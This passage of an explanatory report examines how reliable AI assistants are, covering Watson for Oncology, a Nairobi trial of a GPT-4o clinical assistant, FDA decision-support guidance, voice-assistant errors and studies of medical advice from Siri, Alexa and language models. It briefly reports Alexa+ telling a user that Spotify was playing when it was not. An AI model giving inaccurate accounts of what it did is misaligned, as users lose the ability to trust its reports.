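IBM's most expensive failure in cancer care was a separate project with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Starting in 2012, the two tried to build a tool that would read patients' records and suggest treatments, first for leukaemia. MD Anderson put the project on hold in 2016, having never used the tool in routine care. An audit by the University of Texas System, to which the hospital belongs, put the cost at more than $62 million.

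The auditors examined contracts and payments and expressly declined to judge the science, so their audit does not prove that Watson could not do medicine, though people often cite it as proof. They criticised how the hospital had chosen and paid its suppliers, and noted that the software did not work with the new electronic records system that MD Anderson had since adopted. Without access to current records, the software would be of little use for advising on treatment there, however good its advice.

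In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and analysis products to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which named the new company Merative. The sale was a commercial decision and adds little to the medical evidence.

### Why the quiz was easier

Watson's success on *Jeopardy!* was weak evidence that it could advise on cancer treatment, because its strengths depended on things the clinic did not have, including an answer key. Every old clue used in training had a known answer. For ovarian cancer, Watson's training used 106 invented patients, and the "right" answer was what one or two doctors would have prescribed. Suwanvecho and colleagues name the lack of a reliable standard for the best treatment as the main weakness of concordance studies, and it is an equal problem for training.

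Feedback is also much slower in medicine than in a quiz, where a contestant learns within seconds whether an answer was right. A cancer doctor may wait years to learn whether a patient has survived, and will never know how the same patient would have done on another drug. The recommended treatment may change during those years, whereas the answer to an old quiz clue stays the same. The Bangkok panel judged both Watson's and the doctors' treatment for one rectal cancer to be out of date.

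Finally, a wrong cancer drug can kill, whereas a wrong quiz answer only lost Watson money, so cancer advice needs a high confidence threshold. That threshold works only if the confidence figures are accurate. IBM could check them against old quiz clues, but it had no such easy check in cancer treatment, where specialists disagree and results take years.

### A language-model assistant in Nairobi

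*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested a medical assistant in a more useful way, by comparing clinicians who had it with clinicians who did not. The study took place at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most care comes from clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

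AI Consult checks the clinician's work, whereas Watson for Oncology proposed treatments from scratch. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record to the model. A green mark means the model found no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on, but the clinician still makes the decision.

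Penda randomly gave AI Consult to 57 clinicians at 15 clinics, while 49 worked without it. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors of diagnosis and 13% fewer errors of treatment. These are relative reductions, so they depend on how common errors were to begin with. Korom and colleagues also calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits and one treatment error in every 13.9. Dividing 1 by 18.1 gives a fall of 5.5 percentage points, and if that is 16% of the original rate, the original rate was about 35%. The same arithmetic for all four kinds of error gives these approximate rates:

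| Kind of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% |

The improvement is worthwhile, but even with the tool, the raters found a treatment error in about half of all visits. They found one in 34% of visits even when AI Consult's last mark for the treatment was green, compared with 68% when it was red.

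These gains depended partly on Penda's efforts to get clinicians to act on the software's alerts. In the first month, clinicians often missed or ignored the red alerts, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how their handling of red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display.

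It is less clear that patients got better. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. Whether patients sought care elsewhere could also be misleading. They were less likely to do so after a clinician had given them inappropriate medicine, perhaps because they had received the drugs they wanted.

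Penda's safety reports included one death in each group. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died early in the study, after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a recheck of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts. Reviewers found no case where the tool's advice had caused harm, though in three cases it failed to suggest a safer course.

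The error rates may be unreliable, because two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance. They also judged written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. A typical consultation lasted about 16 minutes with the tool, compared with 13 without it. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and helped analyse the results. Penda had been building decision aids for years, and a clinic without that experience might see smaller gains.

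Still, the random assignment and the comparison group make this much stronger evidence than a concordance rate. Suwanvecho and colleagues had called for a comparison of clinicians with and without the software, followed by long-term studies of patients' health. The Kenyan study provides the comparison for one network of clinics.

### When can a doctor check the advice?

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program of this kind depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis for its recommendations. The agency's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), is not binding, but it explains how the FDA interprets a 2016 law that exempts some software from medical device rules.

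Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exemption. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as test results, patient records or published guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify. Finally, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when deciding how to treat a patient.

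For the last condition, the FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language which information the software used, how its developers built and tested it, and what data they relied on. The software should also show what patient information is missing. One of the agency's examples resembles Watson for Oncology. A program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs can be exempt if it identifies the studies behind the ranking, provides the full reports, and shows the drugs' label warnings. A similar program for depression that leaves out the full reports and the warnings counts as a device.

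Watson for Oncology, as STAT described it, would have had difficulty meeting this standard. Links to journal articles would not have been enough if the ranking really came from the preferences of one or two doctors. To judge the advice on lung cancer, a doctor in Bangkok would have needed to know that it was based on 635 invented patients. IBM instead cited thousands of historical cases on its product page. A bleeding warning next to "bevacizumab" would have given the doctor a chance to catch the error.

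The FDA does not accept that a clinician can properly review advice in an emergency. At its March public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff explained that people are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, when they have no time to consider other information. The FDA therefore treats a program that warns of a stroke or sepsis as a medical device. AI Consult's alerts about the infant's oxygen would probably make it a device too if a company offered it in the United States.

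The 2026 version is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. It still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. The clinician's review then matters more, because a doctor who sees one option has nothing to compare it with. The developer also has to be right that no other option is appropriate, and the Bangkok panel's disagreements with experienced doctors suggest that this is often open to dispute.

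Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is "time critical", and criticises the agency for saying nothing about AI or tools for consumers. The gap on AI matters because a language model can easily write a reason for its advice that may not describe how it arrived at the advice. A clinician can check the stated reason against a guideline or a drug label, but the basis of the recommendation is much harder to review when the model has learned from an enormous body of text and nobody can list the studies behind a particular answer.

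The exemption also relies on clinicians having the time and knowledge to check the advice. A cancer specialist may notice that a bleeding patient should not get bevacizumab. Doctors at a hospital without one have more to gain from good advice, but they are less able to recognise bad advice, even when they can see all its sources.

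## Which everyday tasks do voice assistants do reliably, and for whom?

Voice assistants are most reliable at the short household commands that make up most of their use, such as playing music, switching on lights and setting timers. They are less reliable for people whose speech they often mishear, including people with dementia. Language models have made the newest assistants better at understanding loosely worded requests, but some reviewers have found them slower, and occasionally worse, at simple commands that older ones handled well.

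### What people ask for

*Re-evaluating the Command-and-Control Paradigm in Conversational Search Interactions* (Trippas, Gallagher and Mackenzie, 2024) analyses logs of about 393,000 spoken requests that 173 people made to Google Assistant from 2021 to 2023. Nearly all the users were in the United States or Britain. A program sorted the requests by type.

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Lights, televisions and other connected devices | 26.5% |
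| Playing music or other sound | 19.6% |
| Volume, pause and stop | 17.0% |
| Alarms and timers | 5.6% |
| Weather | 5.4% |
| Factual questions | 5.4% |
| Greetings, jokes and other general requests | 4.9% |
| Time and date | 4.3% |
| Skipping or identifying songs | 3.6% |
| Everything else | 7.7% |

More than half of all sessions consisted of a single interaction, with no others for at least 15 minutes. The assistant gave five or more answers from web pages in only about 70 of roughly 292,000 sessions.

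Older logs show a similar pattern. *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), by Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan and colleagues, covered 82 Alexa users and 88 Google Home users between 2015 and 2017. Music, searches and connected devices were the top three uses on both products. Music is popular with both children and older adults. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), it made up 40% of the answers when 8- to 11-year-olds said what they used speakers for. In *Differences in Interactions with a Conversational Agent*, almost half of older adults' requests to Clova, a Korean assistant, were for music.

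Logs are better at showing what people ask for than how often they get it. Google's logs contained 45,000 entries marked "unknown voice command", about one in ten of the things people said. In the 2015–2017 logs, 11% of Alexa's entries and 17% of Google Home's were requests the device did not understand or other conversation it mistook for a command, according to Mozilla, whose researchers worked on the study. The two products record errors differently, so these figures don't show that Alexa was better. They also leave out every request that the software accepted but got wrong, such as by playing the wrong song. In the survey that Trippas and colleagues ran alongside their log analysis, 85% of users were at least slightly satisfied with Google Assistant, but only 12% were extremely satisfied.

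### Why a wrong song does little harm

The popular tasks are safe for some of the same reasons they are easy. A lamp can do only a few things, so the software has few ways to misunderstand a request about it. The user sees or hears the result at once and can usually correct a mistake with one more sentence.

A voice assistant should sometimes play its best guess at a requested song even when that guess is probably wrong, because a wrong song does little harm. If hearing the wrong song is a fifth as bad as hearing the right one is good, the threshold formula from Watson's quiz gives a minimum confidence of 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%.

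Short exchanges also have fewer steps at which errors can multiply. Six Alexa users interviewed for *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023) described many of their successful requests as a short command followed by a short response, often just a ding. Three found it hard to hold a longer conversation with Alexa.

Alarms are an exception. If an assistant mistakes "five" for "nine", the user may not find out until she has missed her train. The assistant can reduce this risk by repeating the time aloud when it sets the alarm, so that she can check it immediately. A medicine reminder is riskier still, because a person who needs reminding may never notice that the reminder did not come.

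### What blind, disabled and older users gain

Voice commands are more useful to people who can't read a display or reach a switch. Blind and visually impaired people who answered the survey in *Pardon?* (2022) often used assistants to set alarms and timers and to ask the time. They also valued them for audiobooks, phone calls and dictation. Some wanted better walking directions and help with recognising objects.

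*The Use of Smart Speakers in Care Home Residents* looked at 107 care homes. Of these, 103 used the speakers for music and other audio, 62 for information such as news and weather, and 35 for quizzes and games. Only six had made video calls, and four had set reminders. One home connected several devices to make a call bell for a resident who could not leave bed. This was an inventive use of a cheap product, but a call bell has to work every time, and the speakers were not designed to that standard.

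Older people interviewed for *Investigating the Integration and the Long-Term Use of Smart Speakers* mentioned medication reminders and emergency calls, although music was the most common use. Older adults trying Alexa for the first time in *Exploring How Older Adults Use a Smart Speaker–Based Voice Assistant* asked about health in 91 of 234 exchanges. The researchers had given them cards with suggested questions, so the share may be lower when people think of their own questions.

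Counts and interviews like these show that people find the speakers useful, but they don't measure how much the speakers help. To learn whether reminders reduce missed doses, for example, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without a speaker.

The evidence on loneliness has the same weakness. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people with dementia felt that voice assistants helped them cope with loneliness. Those people may well be right, but a new speaker often comes with visits from a researcher or a relative who sets it up, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether the speaker or the visits helped.

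### Whose speech the software gets wrong

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with one made by a person, count the words that the software replaced, left out or added, and divide by the number of words the speaker said:

word error rate = (replaced + left out + added) / words spoken

Word error rate is only a rough guide to how often an assistant does the right thing, because it counts harmless and serious mistakes equally. "Turn off the kitchen light at ten" has seven words, so one mistaken or missing word gives a rate of 1/7, or 14%. The rate is the same whether the software leaves out "the", which does no harm, or writes "on" for "off", which reverses the command.

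The best-known comparison, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Companies have since replaced much of that software, so the figures can't describe today's assistants. Cohn and colleagues still list lower accuracy for African American English as a known weakness of speech recognition, but their sample had only seven Black speakers, too few to show whether the gap has closed.

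A newer study measured speech recognition errors for people with dementia. Researchers used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to transcribe recordings of 83 older Americans reading a set of commands to an Amazon Echo over a video call. Of these, 30 had no cognitive impairment, 28 had mild impairment and 25 had dementia. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, the researchers found that the word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for those without impairment. They found no difference between people with mild impairment and those without.

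The gap was widest for commands to lights and other connected devices, which are among the easiest tasks for most users. It was much narrower with the larger of the two Whisper models tested, so better software can probably reduce it. The test did not use Alexa's own speech recognition, and the researchers left out four people with severe impairment, who had struggled to read the commands.

A high error rate also makes mistakes harder to correct. Repeating a command works well when a passing lorry drowned out the first attempt, but much less well when the software often misrecognizes the speaker's voice, because the second attempt is likely to fail for the same reason. Alexa users in the 2015–2017 logs gave about 18 commands a day on the days they used it. At that rate, a person whose commands succeed 95% of the time would have about one failure a day, compared with about five at 70%. Cohn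 and colleagues note that people who encounter errors early are less likely to use a system later, even if it improves.

Recent evidence on how well the new assistants understand children and different accents comes mostly from individual reviewers. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) found that a five-year-old's pauses and repeated words regularly confused the old Alexa, whereas Alexa+ understood him almost every time. In India, Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review* found that Alexa+ generally understood the reviewer's nine-year-old son and 70-year-old mother, and could switch between English and Hindi. The first test version of Apple's new Siri still misunderstood some non-American accents, according to News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026).

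A language model could plausibly help here, even if the transcript is no better, by using context to correct "chicken light" to "kitchen light".

Some people need an alternative to speech. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) compares voice control with a touch interface in which a language model suggests commands. After the user picks a verb, such as "set", the model suggests eight commands based on the devices in the home and the user's earlier choices.

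### Did Alexa+ get worse at the basics?

Amazon's staff knew before the launch that the new Alexa was slow. *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024) quotes a November 2024 memo that described the delay before a response as "a critical issue". Testers rated their satisfaction at 4.57 out of 7, below Amazon's target of 5.5. These are Amazon's own findings, and the company had no reason to exaggerate the problems, but they describe a version it had not yet released.

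Reviewers of the early-access version of Alexa+ in 2025 found faults in ordinary tasks. 9to5Mac's *Amazon's rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple's slow pace with next-gen Siri* quotes Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who judged it "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks" and said it ignored his requests to cancel an alarm. In *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, Del Rey (2025) reported that Alexa+ told him Spotify was playing when it wasn't. Consumer Reports was more favourable. Its reviewer could say "turn on the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's exact name, and could give several commands in one sentence. But for weeks Alexa+ failed to recognise a motorised curtain that the reviewer had already added to the app.

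Complaints continued after Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026. TechRadar's *Alexa+ is now available for free to everyone in the US* found Reddit users reporting slow responses, lights that failed to connect and broken routines. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*, a German reviewer described naming a lamp and a brightness, only for Alexa+ to try to turn up the heating. He went back to the old version after a week, though several readers replied that Alexa+ worked well for them. People are more likely to post when they have a problem, so complaints show that these faults occur but not how common they are.

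Response speed seems to have improved. VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026), a Spanish-language summary of one woman's year with the product, reports that the time to set a timer or answer a general question fell from 10–15 seconds to 3–5. These timings come from one home, and even 3 seconds is a long wait to set a timer. Notebookcheck found simple commands a few seconds slower on older Echo devices, while users with the newest devices reported faster responses. Delays can also cause errors, because someone who thinks the assistant missed "next song" may repeat the request and skip two songs.

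Amazon claims that people use Alexa+ twice as much, on average, as they used the old Alexa, and that tens of millions have switched. But use is poor evidence of reliability. If Amazon counts every request, a command that fails and is repeated counts twice. TechRadar suggests that the increase may partly reflect how much Alexa+ talks. The average may also leave out people who tried Alexa+ and went back. Amazon could measure reliability more directly by giving both versions the same few thousand ordinary commands and publishing how often each did the right thing.

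### Google's and Apple's replacements

There is less evidence on Amazon's rivals. Two presenters of the technology podcast The Vergecast said that Gemini for Home, the version of Gemini for speakers and other home devices, feels slower than the assistant it replaces, according to Forkast. When a New York Times columnist tested AI in the smart home in March 2026, he could try only Alexa+ because Google declined to give him early access to Gemini. Some of Alexa+'s features did not work, he wrote in The Indian Express' *The smart home never quite worked. Now it’s getting an AI reboot*.

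Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* found Apple's Siri AI smarter and faster than the old Siri, and best at finding things already on the phone, such as the last television episode the reviewer had watched. The phone may need several days to index its contents after the upgrade. Both this review and the one that found trouble with accents covered test versions, so they can't show how well the released version handles timers and lights.

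When Alexa+ opened to all Americans, Alexa users could still return to the original assistant, but Google's phone users could not return to theirs.

### Why a system that can do more may be worse at a timer

The old Alexa ran one fixed operation when asked to "set a timer for ten minutes." A language model has to choose among many tools, which takes more computing, and each extra tool gives it another way to make a mistake. BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* describes a user who asked Alexa+ to turn off a light in ten minutes, and it kept creating and confirming a one-time routine but never switched the light off.

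Amazon could handle simple commands with the old system and send only the harder ones to the language model. Alexa+ combines fixed rules with language models, and 9to5Mac attributes some of its unreliability to that combination. Sorting requests between the two adds a step that can fail. If the sorting and the old system are each right 99% of the time, about 98% of simple commands succeed, assuming that the errors are independent and that a wrongly sorted command fails.

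An assistant can become more reliable on average while getting worse at simple tasks such as setting timers. In an invented example, 95% of a household's requests are simple and 5% are complicated. The old assistant gets 99% of the simple ones right and 20% of the complicated ones, while the new one gets 97% and 80%. Overall success rises from about 95% to 96%, but simple commands fail three times as often. At 18 requests a day, a light or timer command fails about every two days instead of every six. Someone who bought the speaker to switch on the lights would notice those failures long before the better average. A family whose five-year-old could never make the old Alexa understand him might gladly accept the change.

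## What happens when people act on an assistant's advice?

People who ask a voice assistant a medical question may get no usable answer, or one that leads them to do something dangerous. In the best-known test, 29% of the actions people chose after consulting Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant could have harmed them. Language models have far more medical knowledge than those assistants had, but in a large randomised study, people who used them made no better choices than people who used other sources. Most people at home lack the training to recognise a bad answer, unlike the doctors whom Watson advised.

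### Fifty-four people and three assistants

*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory test at Northeastern University in Boston. Siri ran on an iPad, so its users could read the web pages it found. Alexa and Google Assistant ran on small speakers without screens. The researchers added popular medical skills to Alexa, including one from the health site WebMD.

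Each of the 54 participants asked each assistant about two medication problems and one emergency. The researchers wrote the problems so that several facts mattered and a wrong decision could do harm. In one, the participant has a headache, a nut allergy and asthma, and takes a blood thinner. In another, a dinner guest has trouble breathing and her face looks puffy. Participants read each problem, handed it back, and questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes. A researcher then asked what they would do.

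A doctor and a pharmacist rated each action from 0 (no harm) to 4 (death) based on the worst harm it could cause, including harm from repeating it over time. Nobody in the study took a drug or treated a patient.

Participants settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. Of those actions, 49 could have caused some harm, and 27 of the 49 could have caused death.

| Assistant | Tasks | No action reported | Potentially harmful action | Potentially fatal action |
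|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 125 (92%) | 2 | 2 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 72 (56%) | 20 | 7 |
| Siri | 129 | 29 (22%) | 27 | 18 |
| All three | 394 | 226 (57%) | 49 | 27 |

The 29% can't be applied to all medical advice from assistants, because Bickmore and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote problems beyond the assistants' abilities, and the ratings assume the worst case. On the other hand, the participants were probably better placed than the general public. Nearly all of them could read medical terms well, and all were native English speakers, because the assistants had misheard non-native speakers too often in a pilot study. The test can't show how many people have been harmed this way, and in 2021 the same group was still calling for large surveys to find out.

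### How a question about drinking became an alarm

In one problem, the participant takes OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, for chronic back pain and is going out for a friend's birthday. The question is how many drinks they can safely have. The answer is none, because alcohol and opioids together can stop a person's breathing.

The participant told Siri about the drug, the back pain and the night out, and asked how many drinks were allowed. Siri replied that it had set a "chronic back pain one" alarm for 10 p.m. The participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until 10 p.m., and confirmed that interpretation when the researcher checked. The raters judged the plan potentially fatal.

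Siri's reply suggests that speech recognition had worked, at least for "chronic back pain". The software then mistook a medical question for a request to set an alarm. An unwanted alarm is harmless by itself, but this one became dangerous because people expect a reply to relate to what they asked, and this participant found an interpretation that made the reply fit.

Bickmore and colleagues blamed the assistant alone for that case. They examined 44 of the harmful cases closely and attributed 13 to the assistant, 20 to the user and 11 to both. In the most common pattern, seen in nine cases, the user left out a fact from the problem, the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question, and the user acted on the answer. A pharmacist guards against this by asking what else the customer is taking, but these assistants could not hold that sort of conversation.

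Users also left out facts when they rephrased a question the assistant had failed to understand. One participant had read about an elderly man who grabbed his chest and fell down in the street. Siri garbled the first description, so the participant asked more simply what to do if "a guy falls down". Siri found web pages about falls, and the participant planned to keep the man still and press a clean cloth on any bleeding. The simpler question had left out the clutched chest, which pointed to a heart attack. People can't always tell which details of a medical question matter, so shortening one is riskier than shortening a command to switch on a lamp.

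### Was Alexa safer because it failed?

Alexa's failures protected people from acting on bad advice. Its users reported only two harmful actions because they seldom got far enough to report any action. Two of the 11 actions they did report were potentially fatal (18%), the same share as for Siri (18 of 100). Eleven actions are too few for a firm comparison, but nothing here suggests that the answers Alexa did give were safer than Siri's.

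The reasoning behind Watson's confidence threshold helps to show when giving no answer would have been better. Siri's users reported 73 actions that the raters considered harmless and 27 that could have done harm. If the harm from a harmful action is more than 73/27, or about 2.7, times the benefit of a harmless one, these users would have been better off on average without an answer. For Google Assistant, with 37 harmless actions and 20 harmful ones, the figure is about 1.9. When the possible harm includes death, the actual ratio of harm to benefit is surely higher than either figure.

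This assumes that getting no answer does no harm, which the study did not test. The researchers did not rate abandoned tasks. Someone who gives up on Alexa might guess, or might ring a pharmacist, which would be the best outcome. Failed attempts also use up time in an emergency. Participants reported no action in 73 of the 125 emergency tasks. In one of Alexa's two harmful cases, the participant had correctly identified the patient's problem and asked how to treat it, but neither Alexa nor the participant suggested calling 911.

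Alexa's other harmful case shows that even "I don't know" can mislead. The participant had to find out whether ginseng is safe to take with Coumadin, a blood thinner. Alexa defined both correctly. When the participant said "FDA Ginseng", Alexa replied that it didn't know that one, and the participant decided that ginseng was probably safe. Alexa's reply would have been more useful if it had explained what Alexa couldn't do and where to find the answer, for example that Alexa can't check whether two medicines are safe together but a pharmacist can.

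Users' trust did not match the danger. The median trust rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6 for Siri, 4 for Google Assistant and 1 for Alexa, and people said they were most likely to follow Siri's recommendations. Some of this trust was reasonable, since Siri also helped people reach far more harmless actions than the other two did. Participants liked choosing between websites and seeing their question on the screen. But the display didn't prevent the harmful cases, and Bickmore and colleagues concluded that showing people what the software has heard is not enough to keep them safe.

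### Do warnings and repeated questions help?

Three of the same researchers later tested two possible safeguards, a spoken disclaimer and a paraphrase of the user's question. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people each read questions aloud to four simulated assistants, while a researcher controlled the replies behind the scenes. All the advice came from real exchanges in the earlier study and was harmful for the person described in the question.

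Before giving advice, the assistant repeated the question either accurately or in a garbled form based on Siri's real mistakes. Half the time, it followed the advice with a disclaimer that its information was no substitute for a doctor's. Participants then described what they would do.

The disclaimer made people more likely to say they would contact a doctor or another health professional. They said so in 19 of the 64 trials with a disclaimer, compared with 4 of the 64 without one. A plain chi-squared test on these counts gives about 12, much less than the 43.5 in the paper, but either value makes chance an unlikely explanation. Even so, in 45 of the 64 trials with a disclaimer, people did not say they would contact anybody.

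People were more likely to say they would follow harmful advice when the assistant had paraphrased their question correctly (33 of 64 trials) than when it had garbled it (21 of 64). Bickmore and colleagues report a chi-squared of 3.1, with P = .04. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the paraphrase made no difference, and P is the probability that chance would produce a departure at least that large. In the usual two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction, a chi-squared of 3.1 gives a P of about .08. The reported .04 is half that, which is what a test for an effect only in the predicted direction would give. An ordinary chi-squared test on the counts gives 4.6 and a P of about .03, but it treats all 128 answers as independent, although each person gave four. The effect is plausible but needs a larger study.

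If the effect is real, the reason is that people take a correctly repeated question as a sign that the answer is right, when it is good evidence only that the assistant heard them. One participant felt that the assistant had understood her full question and could therefore tell her that the medicine was safe. Repeating the time makes an alarm much safer, but medical advice also requires finding the right answer, which the paraphrase doesn't test.

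A garbled paraphrase did make people more cautious. They said they would look for more information in 26 trials after a garbled paraphrase and in 17 after an accurate one. Bickmore and colleagues therefore recommend that assistants always repeat the question, but warn that this can create misplaced trust. They suggest that an assistant should also check what the user has understood and plans to do. If Siri had asked the participant with back pain about plans for the evening, the reply might have revealed the misunderstanding, provided that Siri could understand it.

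Another weakness of disclaimers is that people get used to them. In interviews after the test, some participants found the warning responsible and even reassuring. Others thought the company was only covering itself, or expected to stop listening if every reply ended the same way. An hour in a laboratory is too short to show how quickly that would happen. The researchers recommend giving the warning only when somebody asks for medical advice that they could act on, which requires the software to recognise such questions. An assistant that mistakes a question about opioids and alcohol for an alarm request would not give the warning.

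The researchers were stricter about products built specifically to give medical advice. They said these products should not accept unrestricted speech or typing at all, and should offer the user a fixed set of choices. Developers can then check every path through the conversation, and users can see from the choices what the product can handle. This would make the product a bounded assistant, but it would also be much less convenient than asking a question in one's own words, as people now do with language models.

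### The coin and the plug

In December 2021, a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa for "a challenge to do". She and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, had been doing physical exercises set by a teacher on YouTube. According to Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*, the family's Echo speaker named a website, ourcommunitynow.com, and read out a challenge from it, which was to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs.

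This can cause electric shocks and fires, but nobody was hurt. Livdahl was in the room and shouted "No, Alexa, no!", Deseret News (2021) reported, and her daughter said she was too smart to try it anyway.

AppleInsider's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live electrical socket with penny* explained that Alexa answered general questions by searching the web, with no guarantee of where the result would come from. When the girl asked for a challenge, Alexa found a page describing the "penny challenge", which had spread on TikTok in 2020. The software had heard her correctly and the page matched her request, but it had no effective check on whether the suggestion was safe to carry out. A high score for how well a page matches a question does not measure safety. Articles about dangerous crazes also tend to describe them to warn readers, so a program that reads out only the description can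 turn a warning into an instruction.

Amazon told the BBC that it had acted quickly to fix the error and had updated Alexa so that it would not recommend such an activity again, according to Boing Boing's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to electrocute herself* (2021). In its statement, Amazon did not explain why nothing had stopped the reply or how much the update covered. The update's scope matters because blocking one web page or the words "penny challenge" would do nothing about the next craze. Amazon could guard against all such crazes by taking challenges only from a list that its staff had approved. Children would get less variety, but that seems a small drawback.

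The family's good sense was the only protection that worked here. Neither of the safeguards from Bickmore's laboratory would have helped much. An accurate paraphrase would only have confirmed that Alexa had recognized the request for a challenge, and a warning to consult a doctor would have been irrelevant. Alexa did name its source, but a ten-year-old can't judge a website by its name.

### Do language models lead to better decisions?

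All this evidence predates language-model assistants, which can follow a long question and ask for missing details. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these abilities help ordinary people. The study randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked. Participants read short medical scenarios from a set of ten. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

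The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, with no human user in between.

| Who decided | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a language model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group on either measure. Because the study assigned people to groups at random, this is strong evidence that the models, as people used them in the study, did not improve people's decisions.

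Much of the information was lost between users and models, in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models' replies also listed several possible conditions, some of them wrong, and users often failed to pick the right one. Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

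People made similar errors in Bickmore's laboratory seven years earlier, where they also left out facts and acted on partial answers. The gap between model and user was much larger for diagnosis (at least 60 percentage points) than for choosing what to do (at least 12). Choosing what to do matters most to somebody deciding whether to go to hospital tonight, and the models themselves got it wrong nearly 44% of the time, so better conversation would solve only part of the problem.

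The assistant that reduced clinicians' errors in Nairobi also used GPT-4o. Those clinicians had examined the patient and recorded the findings, and they could judge the advice. A person at home has to do all of that without training. The contrast suggests that the same model can be useful to a professional but of little use to a patient, although the two studies differed in too many other ways to prove it.

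The scenarios were invented, and people may describe their own pain more fully than pain they have read about. The three models are also old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. Their makers can't show this with an exam, because the old models could already name the condition nearly 95% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, but the results did not predict how real people would do. Companies that want to show their assistants give useful medical advice have to test them with members of the public.

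### When the question is about the news

People also act on news, for example when they vote or try to obey a new law. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate answers, in many languages, from the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The study did not include Alexa or Siri. The broadcasters put 30 common questions to each assistant in May and June 2025 and rated 2,709 answers.

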